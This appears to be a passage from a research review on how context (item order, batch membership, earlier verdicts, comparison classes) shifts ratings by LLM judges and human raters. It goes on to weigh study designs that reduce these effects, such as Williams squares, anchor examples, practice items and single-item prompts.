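The last row differs from the second only in membership, so membership alone accounts for 14.9 − 12.8 = 2.1 points, or about a seventh of the flips. Similarly, the slot accounts for 14.9 − 13.0 = 1.9 points. The remaining 10.9 points come from the order of the other items and from any interaction, where a slot's effect depends on which items share the batch.

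These subtractions work because half the flip rate for a yes-or-no decision equals the average variance that remains when we fix everything the condition keeps the same. If the factors are independent, their variances add up, apart from the interaction.

Across the five smaller models and two tasks, order accounted for 62–80% of the flips and membership for 0–14%. Order looks less dominant on the threshold model's underlying scores, where it accounted for 42–69% of the variance from context, the slot for 9–32% and membership for 1–25%. The figures differ because the number of flips rises steeply with the first small amount of variance and more slowly after that. Since every condition redraws the order, the steep part of the rise counts toward order's share.

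The estimates of the effect of batch membership are imprecise, and the measure the researchers chose in advance exaggerated it. A later run, in which judges graded every batch in nine different orders, established that the effect exists. Membership accounted for 11–22% of the variance from context, clearly above zero for every model and task. Shuffling a batch and voting over the results therefore leaves some of that variance.

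When the other items changed positions, only 4.0% of decisions in the first slot changed, compared with 10–12% in the other slots tested. When the judge decides on the first item, it has read all the texts but hasn't written any verdicts. This suggests that its earlier verdicts affect its later decisions, in addition to any effect from the other texts.

In very long batches, an item's position can also affect how accurately it is judged. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) had LLM judges score 90 passages for relevance to a query, in 15 random orders. With all 90 in one prompt, the judges could barely tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones near the end. With 30 per prompt, their accuracy was much more even across positions. Because the orders were random, the decline near the end cannot be due to worse passages coming last.

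### Editing the texts and the earlier verdicts

To test whether the effect comes from the other texts or from the judge's earlier verdicts, Xie and Alanwar stopped the judge just before it graded a target item. They changed part of what it had read or written, then recorded its new probabilities for the target. They tested 200 targets per task, each once in the middle of a batch and once at the end. The figures below are for harm and short answers.

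| Edit | Decisions on the target that changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts from another batch, same texts | 7–23% |
| Other texts from another batch, same verdicts | 9–26% |
| Both from the other batch | 9–22% |
| The judge's own earlier verdicts, shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced by those the same items get alone | 2–12% |
| Earlier verdicts one level lower | 8–54% |
| Earlier verdicts one level higher | 5–33% |

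Both the texts and the verdicts matter, but we can't read the first two rows as their separate contributions, because changing both often had less effect than changing just one. Changing only one leaves the judge with verdicts that don't fit the texts, and this mismatch seems to make it less certain. When a mismatch moved the target's probability away from its values in both matching contexts, the probability almost always moved closer to 50%.

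The edits to the level of earlier verdicts could also show whether judges shift later verdicts toward the earlier ones (assimilation) or away from them (contrast), but Xie and Alanwar report only how many decisions changed, not in which direction.

### Fewer acceptances after an acceptance

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, do report the direction of the effect. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 30 research proposals in a single prompt and asked for an accept-or-reject verdict on each proposal. They repeated this 200 times in random orders, using the same orders for all three judges.

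Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9). Up to about half of the gap could arise even if the verdicts did not influence each other, because an accepted proposal cannot come up again in the same batch, so the remaining pool is slightly weaker.

To deal with this, Li and Ding fitted a model that accounts for the quality of each proposal. For proposal v in slot j of batch t, it is

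log-odds of acceptance = θ_v + β₁Y_(j−1) + β₂Y_(j−2) + β₃Y_(j−3) + γF_j + u_t.

- θ_v is the quality of the proposal.
- Y is an earlier verdict, 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, so the β terms measure the serial effect of the last three verdicts.
- F_j is 1 in the first slot and 0 elsewhere, so γ is the effect of coming first.
- u_t is the leniency of the whole batch, which varies randomly from batch to batch.

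All three judges were less likely to accept a proposal if they had just accepted the previous one. The effect of the previous verdict, β₁, was −0.53 for Gemini and −1.06 for Claude. If a proposal has a 50% chance of acceptance after a rejection, its chance after an acceptance is 37% with Gemini and 26% with Claude. Claude's verdicts also depended on the two verdicts before that, and after three acceptances in a row the chance falls to 15%.

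These drops are larger than the raw gap because some proposals get almost the same verdict whatever comes before them, and because a lenient batch contains many acceptances in a row, which makes neighbouring verdicts more alike and hides part of the contrast.

Being listed first lowered a proposal's log-odds of acceptance by 0.53 when Gemini was the judge but raised them by 1.88 when Claude was. Under the fitted model, Claude would accept the first of six equally good proposals 91% of the time, the second 42% of the time, and each later one about 51% of the time. The second proposal's rate is low because Claude usually accepts the first, and accepting one proposal makes it less likely to accept the next.

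Leniency also varied a good deal between batches, most of all for GPT-5.4-mini. A proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance in an average batch would have a 25% chance in a batch one standard deviation stricter. Every batch contained the same 30 proposals, so the variation must come from their order or from randomness in the judge's output.

The model predicts new batches well. Li and Ding collected 100 of them and measured how often each kind of verdict came one, two or three places after another. 34 of the 36 frequencies fell within the model's 95% prediction intervals, which were at most 5.5 points wide.

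A model can predict verdicts well without explaining why the judges behave this way. This one includes the previous verdict but not the quality of the previous proposal, so β₁ combines a reaction to the verdict with contrast against the proposal itself. The study of asylum judges and loan officers had the same problem. Here the data could largely resolve it, because each proposal appears 200 times. When a borderline proposal was accepted in some batches and rejected in others, we could compare the verdicts on the proposals that came next. If those verdicts still differed after adjusting for each batch's leniency, the cause would be the earlier verdict rather than the earlier proposal's quality.

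### Threshold priming

Relevance judgments are scores for how well a document answers a search query. In a 2013 experiment, Scholer and colleagues found that people gave documents higher scores after reading irrelevant ones than after reading relevant ones. Researchers call this threshold priming because the earlier documents seem to set the threshold for later ones.

*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* repeated the test with LLM judges on ten queries. The target passages all deserved a 2 on a relevance scale from 0 to 3. Each set of targets appeared after passages that deserved a 3 in one batch and after passages that deserved a 0 in another. The table shows how many points higher the targets scored after the 0s than after the 3s, averaged over the queries. Positive numbers mean contrast.

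| Judge | 4 earlier passages, 4 targets | 4 earlier passages, 8 targets | 8 earlier passages, 8 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

The effects on the two GPT models are too large and persistent to come only from contrast with the immediately preceding passage. If only the first of four targets shifted, it would have to move by 2.4 points on a three-point range to produce GPT-4's average shift of 0.59. The average would also halve with eight targets, but it fell only to 0.50. More plausibly, the earlier passages set the scale for the whole batch, as in the range-frequency model, or each verdict influences the next.

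The negative figure for Llama 2 70B is weak evidence of assimilation. It is barely distinguishable from zero, and the effect differed across queries, with five showing significant assimilation and two showing significant contrast.

The experiment changed the earlier texts, the verdicts on them and the membership of the batch together. Putting the very good or very bad passages after the targets would help separate the effects of these changes. The judge would still read the same texts before scoring anything, but it would score the targets before writing verdicts on those passages. If the contrast remained, the verdicts could not be its main cause.

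In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 49 queries and newer Llama models. They tried to reduce the effect by telling the judge to adopt a certain personality. A low-neuroticism prompt reduced the gap between the two sets of scores in six of eight test settings for each of the three models. A high-agreeableness prompt reduced it in all eight for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5.

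The study measured the size of the gap but not its sign, so it doesn't show whether the newer models contrast or assimilate. The personality prompts may also reduce the gap by making the judge distinguish less between passages. A judge that gave every passage a 2 would show no priming, and the researchers did not check whether the scores remained accurate.

### Contrast, or a pull towards earlier verdicts?

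Most of these batching results show contrast. Temkit reports the opposite for separate turns in a conversation, with a one-sided history pulling the next verdict towards itself. But as the previous section explained, this conflicts with how the paper defines its score. By that definition, any history made "yes" more likely, especially a negative one.

Another of Temkit's results fits the same reading. Judges gave the most common verdict in the history 5.5 points more often than in a fresh conversation when it was right for the new item, and 11.6 points less often when it was wrong. Temkit interprets the second figure as judges staying close to the evidence and resisting the history. But the score measures the change from a fresh conversation, so a judge that only resisted the history would score zero. A general shift towards "yes" would explain both figures, since "yes" was the right answer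 for two-thirds of the test items and verdicts on the clearly bad items barely changed.

There may therefore be no conflict between Temkit's data and the batching studies. But Yao and colleagues did find a pull towards the decisions recorded for past cases. Several differences between these designs could explain why recorded verdicts attracted judges there while an acceptance repelled them in Li and Ding's batches:

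- **Similarity.** Yao and colleagues showed judges nearly identical past cases, whose decisions could serve as precedents. A verdict on one research proposal says little about whether a different one deserves acceptance.
- **Who made the decision.** The past cases came with decisions already recorded. In a batch, the judge has just written the earlier verdicts itself.
- **Reading order.** In a batch, the judge reads every text before its first verdict and can compare them all. In a conversation, it sees each new item only after it has judged the last.
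- **Mixed or one-sided verdicts.** Li and Ding's judges accepted 57–69% of proposals, so an acceptance was nothing unusual. In Temkit's one-sided histories, 90% of the verdicts were the same, which could suggest that nearly all items deserve that verdict.
- **The comparison.** Temkit compares verdicts after a history with verdicts in a fresh conversation, which includes the effect of seeing any other items at all. Li and Ding compare acceptances with rejections inside the same batches.

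Both effects could also operate in the same batch. A few early acceptances might make a judge more lenient for the rest of the batch, while each acceptance makes the judge less likely to accept the next item. Li and Ding's model would capture much of the lasting effect in its leniency term, u_t, and the item-to-item effect in β₁. The large variation in leniency that they found is consistent with such a lasting effect, although chance could also produce that variation.

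An experiment could settle the question by placing the same borderline items after ten others and independently varying four things: whether the ten items are good or bad, whether most of their verdicts are passes or fails, whether the last verdict is a pass or a fail, and whether everything is in one prompt or in separate turns. The explanations predict different changes in the pass rate. Researchers would have to write the earlier verdicts themselves, as Xie and Alanwar did in their edits.

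| Explanation | Good items instead of bad, same verdicts | Mostly passes instead of fails, same items | Last verdict a pass, same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast with the items | Falls | No change | No change |
| Avoiding a streak | No change | Falls | Falls |
| Pull towards the overall history | No change | Rises | No change |
| Pull towards the last verdict | No change | Little change | Rises |

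Comparing the one-prompt and separate-turn versions would then show whether the format changes these effects. The experiment would be cheap because, with pass rates near 50%, about 1,100 independent verdicts on each side of a comparison would give an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference, roughly the size of the raw gap for Gemini.

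## When a shift caused by context is an error

It is tempting to call every context effect a mistake, on the following grounds:

1. A standalone score should report a property of the item, such as how helpful or harmful an answer is.
2. The other items in the session, and the item's place among them, are not properties of the item.
3. If the score of an unchanged item changes with them, the two scores cannot both be right, so the evaluator was wrong at least once.

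This does not show which score is wrong. If the rice answer gets a 2 alone and a 3 after three bad answers, both scores may be wrong, because the answer may deserve a 4.

Step 1 assumes there is a right score to report. Camuffo and colleagues say the standard comes from the researcher's rubric, not from the model that applies it, so the right score would be the one the rubric implies. But many rubrics don't imply a single score. If minor omissions earn a 4 and serious ones a 3, an answer missing a sentence about cooling rice could earn either score. A shift from 3 to 4 is then arbitrary rather than wrong. It is still a defect if it leads to two equally good answers being treated differently.

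Step 2 is true, but other items can contain information relevant to this one. For example, another answer in the queue might mention that harmful bacteria can grow in cooked rice at room temperature. A rater who didn't know this would then have good reason to mark the rice answer down. The argument still holds, because one of the rater's scores is mistaken, but it is the score given without context, which would have been too high.

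### Good compared with what?

Step 3 is more vulnerable. Words like "good" and "severe" may mean little without a comparison class, the set of things someone compares an item with. Someone can be tall for a jockey but short for a basketball player. Likewise, a 3 in one session and a 4 in another could both be correct for the same answer if each score means "compared with the answers in this session".

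Hsee and colleagues tested how people judge without a comparison class by asking 294 students to rate a fictional foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10. Each student saw one of four possible scores for the applicant on an unfamiliar exam. Some knew nothing else about the exam's scores, some knew the average (1,250), and some knew the worst and best scores (1,100 and 1,400).

| What the students knew | Rating for 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
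|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other scores | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The worst and best scores | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Other applicants could not influence the students in the first row, yet these students rated the worst score almost the same as the best. A rater scoring the first chatbot answer of a project may have similar difficulty telling answers apart. After forty answers, the rater has some idea of the range of quality, so a change in their scores could be an improvement. This only helps if the forty answers are representative, because a rater who has seen only bad answers has learned the wrong range.

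### Judging items together or alone

A preference can reverse between joint and separate evaluation when one attribute is hard to judge alone, as with the two programmers in the first section. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 202 students how much they would pay for two CD players. One had a distortion of 0.003% and held 5 discs, while the other had a distortion of 0.01% and held 20. The students knew that lower distortion meant better sound. Those who saw both players offered $228 for the one with better sound and $204 for the other. Those who saw only one player offered $212 if it was the one with better sound and $256 if it was the other.

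Judging options together isn't automatically better than judging them separately, but in some cases the separate judgments are clearly wrong. Hsee (1998) compared a dinner set of 24 intact pieces with one that contained the same 24, seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People valued the smaller set more when they saw only one set, and the larger set more when they saw both. A buyer could throw the broken pieces away, so the larger set can't be worth less. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (SIPS, 2025) describes a replication of three of Hsee's 1998 studies with 403 participants. The replication again found that people judging the options separately preferred the lesser one, but it found weaker support for the opposite preference when people judged them together.

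Comparison can also reduce reliance on stereotypes. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, had 554 participants act as employers. The candidates had completed two rounds of a task, either adding numbers or finding words in a grid. Employers could hire a candidate they were shown or take a random person from the pool. They earned a dollar for each correct answer the person they chose had given in the second round. They knew each candidate's sex and first-round score, and that the pool had averaged 10. Some employers saw a single candidate who had scored 9 or 10. Others saw a man and a woman, one of whom had scored 9 and the other 10. First-round scores predicted second-round performance, but sex did not.

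| Adding task | Hired the man who scored 9 | Hired the woman who scored 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers who saw one candidate | 65% | 44% |
| Employers who saw both | 3% | 57% |

Across both tasks, about 51% of employers chose the weaker candidate in separate evaluation and about 8% in joint evaluation. Some of this drop comes from the extra option in joint evaluation, which lowers the chance of picking the weaker candidate at random from 50% to 33%.

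Bohnet and colleagues suggest that employers may reason more carefully when they compare, or may learn about men and women in general from the second candidate. The learning explanation needs very uncertain employers. Suppose an employer expects men to score h above the pool's average and women h below it. In the model that Bohnet and colleagues use, seeing this pair makes the woman a better bet than a random draw only if

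h < τ²/σ²,

where τ is the standard deviation of the employer's uncertainty about h, and σ is that of individual scores, about 3 in the adding task. An employer who expects men to solve just one more problem than women (h = 0.5) would need a τ of at least 2.2. That means seeing a one-in-six chance that women are ahead by more than three problems. It is more likely that employers simply noticed that 10 is more than 9.

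Side-by-side evaluation can mislead too. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that people who judge options separately neglect features that are hard to assess alone, while people who judge them together may give too much weight to features that are easy to compare. Hsee and colleagues describe a shopper who buys the uglier of two loudspeakers because it sounds slightly better in the shop. At home, the shopper has nothing to compare the sound with but sees the ugly speaker every day. Most chatbot users also have nothing to compare an answer with, because they read one at a time.

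Some experimental evidence supports this worry. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a study in which people who compared scenarios overestimated how much happier an author would be after selling 160 books rather than 80. The replication reproduced that result, but the database records the replication's overall outcome as mixed.

LLM judges can also do worse when they compare answers than when they score each one separately. In experiments by Tripathi and colleagues, an assertive or flattering tone changed far more pairwise preferences than absolute scores. This is compatible with the hiring results if comparison gives more weight to any difference between two items. The candidates differed in a score that predicted performance, whereas some of the paired answers followed the instructions equally well and differed only in style.

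### Judging alone is a context too

People who see only one item still compare it with what is normal for its category, according to norm theory, which Hsee and colleagues use to explain some of these reversals. Students who saw only one gift rated a friend who gave them a $45 scarf as more generous than one who gave them a $55 coat. The scarf came from a shop where scarves cost up to $50, and the coat from one where coats cost up to $500. A rater who judges each response against others of its kind could make the same mistake, scoring a nasty joke as more harmful than a medical answer with a slightly wrong drug dose, even though the dose could injure someone.

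LLM judges provide more direct evidence that a verdict on an item alone is not necessarily more accurate than one made in context. Xie and Alanwar had their five smaller models grade harm and short answers in fifteen random batches, then took a majority vote on each item. This vote differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8–18% of cases, depending on the model and task. Where the two differed, the majority vote matched the human label more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of model and task, with a high of 83%. In the other six, the verdict on the item alone did at least as well.

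The comparison slightly favours batching, because it compares fifteen batch verdicts with one solitary verdict. Xie and Alanwar therefore also checked how often a single batch disagreed with a majority of other batches, after adjusting the cut-offs so that batch and solitary grading gave the same number of positive decisions. A single batch disagreed with the majority on 11.0% of items and the solitary verdict on 10.4%, so by this measure grading an item alone differs from the majority about as often as grading it in one more random batch.

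Solitary grading still has the advantage of being separable, even when its verdicts are wrong.

### Choosing a comparison class and keeping it

These objections show that a score may need a comparison class, but they don't justify changing the class from one item to the next. Suppose the score is

Y_i = g(q_i, R),

where q_i is the quality of item i and R is the comparison class. If R is whatever the rater has seen so far, equally good answers can get different scores, and nobody can compare those scores without knowing what each rater had seen. If R is the same for every item, the score depends only on the item, and the rater is separable again.

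Hsee's CD player study shows that information about a fixed class of items can replace a second item. The preference reversal disappeared among students who were told that distortion usually ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%. Those who saw both players offered $222 for the one with better sound and $186 for the other, while those who saw only one offered $222 and $177, respectively.

A single reference number may not be enough, however. Bohnet and colleagues told every employer the pool's average, but many who saw a man with a below-average score in the adding task still hired him. The students who knew only the average exam score mostly separated good scores from bad ones and distinguished little within each group. Camuffo and colleagues point to a fuller method from human coding, which defines each point on the scale with concrete examples of behaviour.

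Someone also has to choose the comparison class, because the data can't determine it. Chatbot Arena voters became harsher towards models that hadn't changed. They were right to do so if they meant "bad compared with the chatbots now available". If they meant "bad at answering my question", either their standard had drifted or they had become better at spotting mistakes. *Decisions about Decisions* (2023) concludes that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable, and that the right approach depends on the goal.

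### Thresholds, rankings and training labels

Whether a reply passes or fails a safety threshold should depend on its possible consequences. Instructions for making a poison are no safer because the previous reply explained how to make a worse one. A shift that moves such a reply across the cut-off is therefore an error, even if the rater's reaction is understandable. A relative standard would also hide a general change. If all of a company's models became more dangerous, raters who compared the models' replies only with one another could keep failing the same share.

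In a ranking of models, only differences matter. Suppose model A deserves an average of 3.6 and model B an average of 3.4. A context that raises both by 0.5 does no harm to the ranking, but one that raises only B by 0.3 reverses it. In general, if context shifts their averages by s_A and s_B, the order is wrong when

s_B − s_A > q_A − q_B,

where q_A and q_B are the averages they deserve and A is the better model.

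Ranking involves comparison, so there is a good case for showing raters two answers together. In the aesthetic ratings from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the correlation between each annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for pairwise judgments and from 0.71 to 0.87 for standalone scores. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since raters who all prefer an assertive tone will also agree.

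When scores are used to train a reward model, any part of a score that came from the rater's session is an error, even if the rater had a good reason for it, because the model predicts the score from the prompt and answer alone. If answers are assigned to sessions at random, the model learns to predict the average score across sessions, so its scores are relative to the typical mix of answers in the queue, even though nobody chose that mix as the standard. If medical answers always follow excellent ones and raters mark them down by contrast, the model learns to undervalue medical answers.

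Training on comparisons, as Ji and Chen did, removes any shift that affects both answers equally, but showing annotators answers in pairs may also change what they pay attention to. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared annotators' ratings, from 1 to 7, of single responses with their ratings of responses shown in pairs. The two sets of ratings implied inconsistent preferences in 58% of 500 comparisons. If ties were impossible, random judgments would disagree only about half the time, so ties probably account for much of the inconsistency. The paper attributes the inconsistency to annotators focusing on different qualities in the two formats.

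Separate ratings may be closer to the experience of a user who reads one answer, but that user may not notice what the answer leaves out. Someone who has never heard that cooked rice needs prompt refrigeration won't notice that the warning is missing. A rater will probably notice after seeing a second answer that includes it.

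## Designs that prevent or balance context effects

A project can deal with context effects before scoring starts by spreading them evenly over the items, giving raters a scale to start from, limiting how tired raters get, or keeping the other items out of view. Each design leaves some context effects in place, so the choice depends on which effect would do the most harm.

### A separate random order for each rater

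The easiest design is to shuffle the items separately for each rater. The order then favors no model on average, but context effects still add random variation to individual scores.

Averaging over raters reduces this scatter, but only if their orders differ. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of the shifts that context causes, and σ_e that of all other differences between raters. The average score from m raters then has variance

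(σ_c² + σ_e²)/m with separate orders,

σ_c² + σ_e²/m with one shared order.

Suppose σ_c is 0.3 and σ_e is 0.8 on a five-point scale, and 15 people rate each answer. The average has a standard deviation of 0.22 with separate orders and 0.36 with a shared one. With a shared order, adding raters cannot bring it below 0.3. Beck and colleagues' tweet study and Mathur and colleagues' translation study both collected about 15 labels per item and showed all the workers in a batch the same order.

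Items need to be shuffled across the whole project. If raters score model A on Monday and model B on Tuesday, they may use a different scale each day, and randomizing the order within each day can't prevent this. Mixing the models within every session avoids the problem. However, shuffling can't remove a shift that affects all items alike, such as all raters becoming stricter over a month.

Averaging over random orders can also make comparisons between two groups of items misleading. Li and Ding simulated a judge that assessed two groups of 15 items with the same average quality, measured in log-odds of acceptance. Quality varied widely in one group and hardly at all in the other. The average verdicts favoured the more varied group in 83% of simulations with 30 batches and 98% with 150. A test at the 5% level found a difference in 18% of simulations with 30 batches and 55% with 150, so more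 data made this false finding more likely.

The cause is the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities. A judge accepts a proposal with log-odds of −2 about 12% of the time and one with log-odds of 1 about 73% of the time, for an average of 43%. Two proposals with log-odds of −0.5 have the same average log-odds, but the judge accepts them only 38% of the time. This difference would occur without any context effect. The more varied pair does get more acceptances, so the difference is an error only if the goal is to estimate the average log-odds. Correcting it takes a statistical model rather than a better order of proposals.

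### Balancing slots and neighbours

Random ordering balances the positions only over many orderings. If a judge sees six items in six random orders, a particular item has a one-in-three chance of never coming first. This imbalance matters with a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5, which strongly favoured the first proposal in Li and Ding's batches.

A Latin square balances position by using as many orders as there are items, with each item in each slot exactly once. But the simplest Latin square for four items (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) puts B straight after A in three of its four orders. If A is a weak answer and raters show a contrast effect, B's rating is inflated in those three orders.

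A Williams square balances the neighbours as well:

| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

In the four orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, each item appears once in each position. Each of the twelve possible ordered pairs of neighbours also appears once: AB, BD and DC in the first order, BC, CA and AD in the second, CD, DB and BA in the third, and DA, AC and CB in the fourth.

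To build the square, the items are numbered from 0 to 3. The first order is 0, 1, 3, 2, and each further order adds 1 to every number, with 0 coming after 3. The steps along the first order are +1, +2 and +3 (from 3 round to 2), so every possible distance occurs once. Across the four orders, each of these steps starts once from every item. The same zigzag, 0, 1, n − 1, 2, n − 2 and so on, works for any even number of items. It can't work for an odd number, because the steps from 1 to n − 1 add up to n(n − 1)/2, which is a multiple of n when n is odd, so the order would have to end on the item it started with. Projects with an odd number of items usually use two squares, which together contain every pair twice.

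A small imbalance remains because no item follows itself. Suppose contrast shifts each score by −c(q_prev − q̄), where q_prev is the quality of the item just before and q̄ is the average quality of the four. The first item in each order doesn't shift. Item i follows each of the others once, so over the four orders its average shift is

−(c/4) × Σ_(j≠i) (q_j − q̄) = (c/4)(q_i − q̄).

Contrast therefore widens the gap between any two items by a factor of 1 + c/4. Assimilation makes c negative and so narrows the gap, but the ranking stays correct in both cases.

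Williams squares improve only modestly on plain shuffling. Li and Ding simulated how often average verdicts identify the best of six items. With a judge modelled on Claude, random orders succeeded 47–48% of the time, and Williams squares raised this by 1.2, 2.0 and 3.1 percentage points with 6, 12 and 18 batches. With a judge modelled on Gemini, whose acceptance rate hardly depends on the slot, the squares made no detectable difference. Nearly all the variation in Claude's acceptance rate across slots comes from the first slot, so the gain shrinks in longer batches, where each item appears first less often. A statistical model fitted to randomly ordered batches did about as well as the squares or slightly better.

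The square also balances only which item comes immediately before each one, while Claude's verdicts depended on the last three. It doesn't change which items appear together, since every order contains the same ones. The balance is exact only when the project runs whole squares, so 30 proposals need a multiple of 30 batches.

Balancing the order of single answers is not feasible with human raters, because 200 answers would need 200 raters. A project that compares four models can balance the order of the models instead. Raters see blocks of four answers, one from each model and each to a different prompt, and each block follows one of the orders in the square. The last answer in one block and the first in the next form an extra pair of neighbours, and randomising the sequence of blocks spreads these pairs across the models.

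### Giving raters the scale in advance

Raters who know what each score looks like have less need to infer it from the other answers in the queue. Vague definitions don't help much. *Consistent Human Evaluation* (2022), a study of translation ratings, describes how evaluators in the 1990s scored how much of the original's meaning a translation kept, with a 3 out of 5 defined as "much meaning". A guide could instead give a fixed example for every score, such as a food-storage answer without the cooling warning as a 3. Hsee's CD-player study gives this some support, because stating a range removed the preference reversal. But its participants judged only one or two products, so it doesn't show that examples keep raters' use of a scale consistent through a long queue.

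Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2015), in *A theory-based intervention to prevent calibration effects in serial sport performance evaluations*, tested the effect of showing judges examples from both ends of the scale before they grade. Handball coaches graded 20 videos from a children's talent test, in a new random order for each coach. The children either dribbled round a course or did a short gymnastics routine. Half the coaches first watched the two best and two worst performances from an earlier test. The table shows how often coaches gave the best or the worst possible grade.

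| | First ten videos | Last ten videos |
|---|---|---|
| Dribbling, no examples | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Dribbling, examples first | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Gymnastics, no examples | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| Gymnastics, examples first | 11.5% | 10.8% |

Coaches without examples avoided extreme grades at first and coaches with examples didn't, as the calibration account predicts. Four short videos are an easy remedy. But the 1.3% is only two grades out of 150, given by 15 coaches, and the analysis treats each coach's grades as independent. When Fasold and colleagues also counted the second-best and second-worst grades as extreme, the early caution disappeared in gymnastics.

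The experiment also lacks a group that watched four average performances first, so any kind of warm-up might have worked. It doesn't show that the extra extreme grades were deserved, either. In gymnastics, coaches who had seen the examples gave extreme grades more often even in the last ten videos, when the other coaches had also seen plenty of performances. The examples may have encouraged coaches to use the whole scale.

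Showing examples of both ends of the scale would fix only part of it. In the range-frequency model, a score also depends on how many of the session's items are worse, which these examples don't determine. Examples for the middle scores might help, and so would a representative mix of answers in every session.

In a short series, raters can see every performance before scoring any. This seems to have removed raters' caution early in the series in the oral-examination experiments. But Fasold and colleagues consider it impractical for long series because it relies on memory, and the first and last performances may then carry too much weight.

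#### Practice items

Practice items let raters try out the scale on answers that don't count. In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024) asked online workers to score how positive 15 food reviews were, from 1 to 5. Each review's correct score was the average given by a large group of workers who had read the reviews in random orders. Workers who began with very positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and those who began with very negative ones gave higher scores, which suggests a contrast effect. Without practice, errors were 19% larger on the first five reviews than on the last five.

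Toker and colleagues then looked for three practice reviews that would reduce errors on the other 15. A model trained on earlier sessions suggested four rules:

- Don't begin with a review from the most positive or most negative fifth.
- Make the second review very negative.
- Make the third one close to the middle of the scale.
- For the second and third, pick reviews on which people largely agree.

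The model was weak at telling sessions with large errors from sessions with small ones. It was right 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Practice reviews that followed its rules still worked quite well. The table shows the average error per review, in points.

| | No practice | Three random reviews | Three chosen reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of food reviews | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
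| Second set of food reviews | 0.44 | Not tested | 0.34 |
| Hotel reviews | 0.21 | Not tested | 0.16 |

These figures leave out the unavoidable error that arises because the correct scores are decimals and the workers had to give whole numbers. That error adds about 0.19 points in the first set. When it is included, the chosen reviews reduced the total error in that set by about 14%, rather than the 19% that Toker and colleagues report.

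Practice on three random reviews brought 0.04 of the 0.11-point improvement, so any practice helped. It is less certain that choosing the reviews carefully helps more. Workers with chosen practice appear to have read the same three reviews in both food experiments, and those three may have worked well for reasons unrelated to the rules used to choose them. The hotel experiment used new practice reviews and shows that the rules can produce a useful set for another subject, but it had no random-practice group, so it can't show that chosen reviews work better than random ones.

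Three extra reviews add 20% to a queue of 15 but only 1.5% to a queue of 200. The benefit per review is probably also smaller in a longer queue, because workers without practice improved until, by the end of the 15 reviews, their errors were about as small as those of the practised workers at the start. Toker and colleagues suggest adding more practice sets along the way but haven't tested this.

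In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, the comparison of ten chatbots, participants first rated five practice questions with example answers from across the scale and discussed them as a group. They had to reach 80% agreement with expert ratings before they could start the main task. Their later ratings agreed well with one another, with a reliability of 0.84, but everyone did the practice, so we can't tell how much of that agreement came from it.

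Translation researchers also use "calibration" to mean a set of items that all annotators score, so that researchers can compare the annotators. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (2024) uses such sets to study how annotators vary. *Consistent Human Evaluation* uses calibration to make scores comparable across evaluators and languages, and reports that the adjusted scores agreed better with automatic measures. Both approaches deal with differences between raters after they have scored, whereas practice items are meant to change how raters score.

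### Session limits and breaks

Participants in the ten-chatbot study were limited to 60 ratings per session and told to take breaks between sessions. The study also used a balanced Latin square for the order of presentation, to spread any remaining fatigue evenly over models and questions. The balance can only have been approximate, because a square for ten models requires a multiple of ten participants and the study had 47.

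No group worked without the cap, so its benefit is untested. The cap may also rarely have applied. Participants reported spending about 60 hours on the 620 answers, or nearly six minutes each. At that pace, a full session of 60 answers would have taken almost six hours, but participants reported working only one to four hours a day.

Research in other fields doesn't show where to set the cap. The decline in university marks could reflect a stricter standard, which a break may not undo, and the Swedish nurses' ratings did not differ before and after breaks. An annotation project could learn more by randomly assigning raters caps of 20, 60 or 120 answers and comparing their late scores with a fresh rater's scores for the same answers.

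Very short sessions may contain a higher proportion of cautious ratings, made before judges have settled into a scale. Fasold and colleagues cite earlier research in which settling took nine or ten ratings. If judges start cautiously again every session, ten such ratings make up a sixth of a 60-answer session but half of a 20-answer one. Showing the same few examples at the start of each session might prevent this, though nobody in these studies tried it.

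### One item per prompt

LLM judges allow a more complete solution because each item can be judged in a fresh prompt, where the judge doesn't see the other items. This is safer than telling a judge to ignore its earlier verdicts, which worked in some tests and failed in others.

People who run their own models can get the same result inside one long prompt by using an attention mask, which limits the parts of the text the model can use at each step. According to Xie and Alanwar, this requires that the model use only the shared instructions and the current item when it processes that item and produces its verdict, and that the item's label and position number not depend on where the item appears in the prompt.

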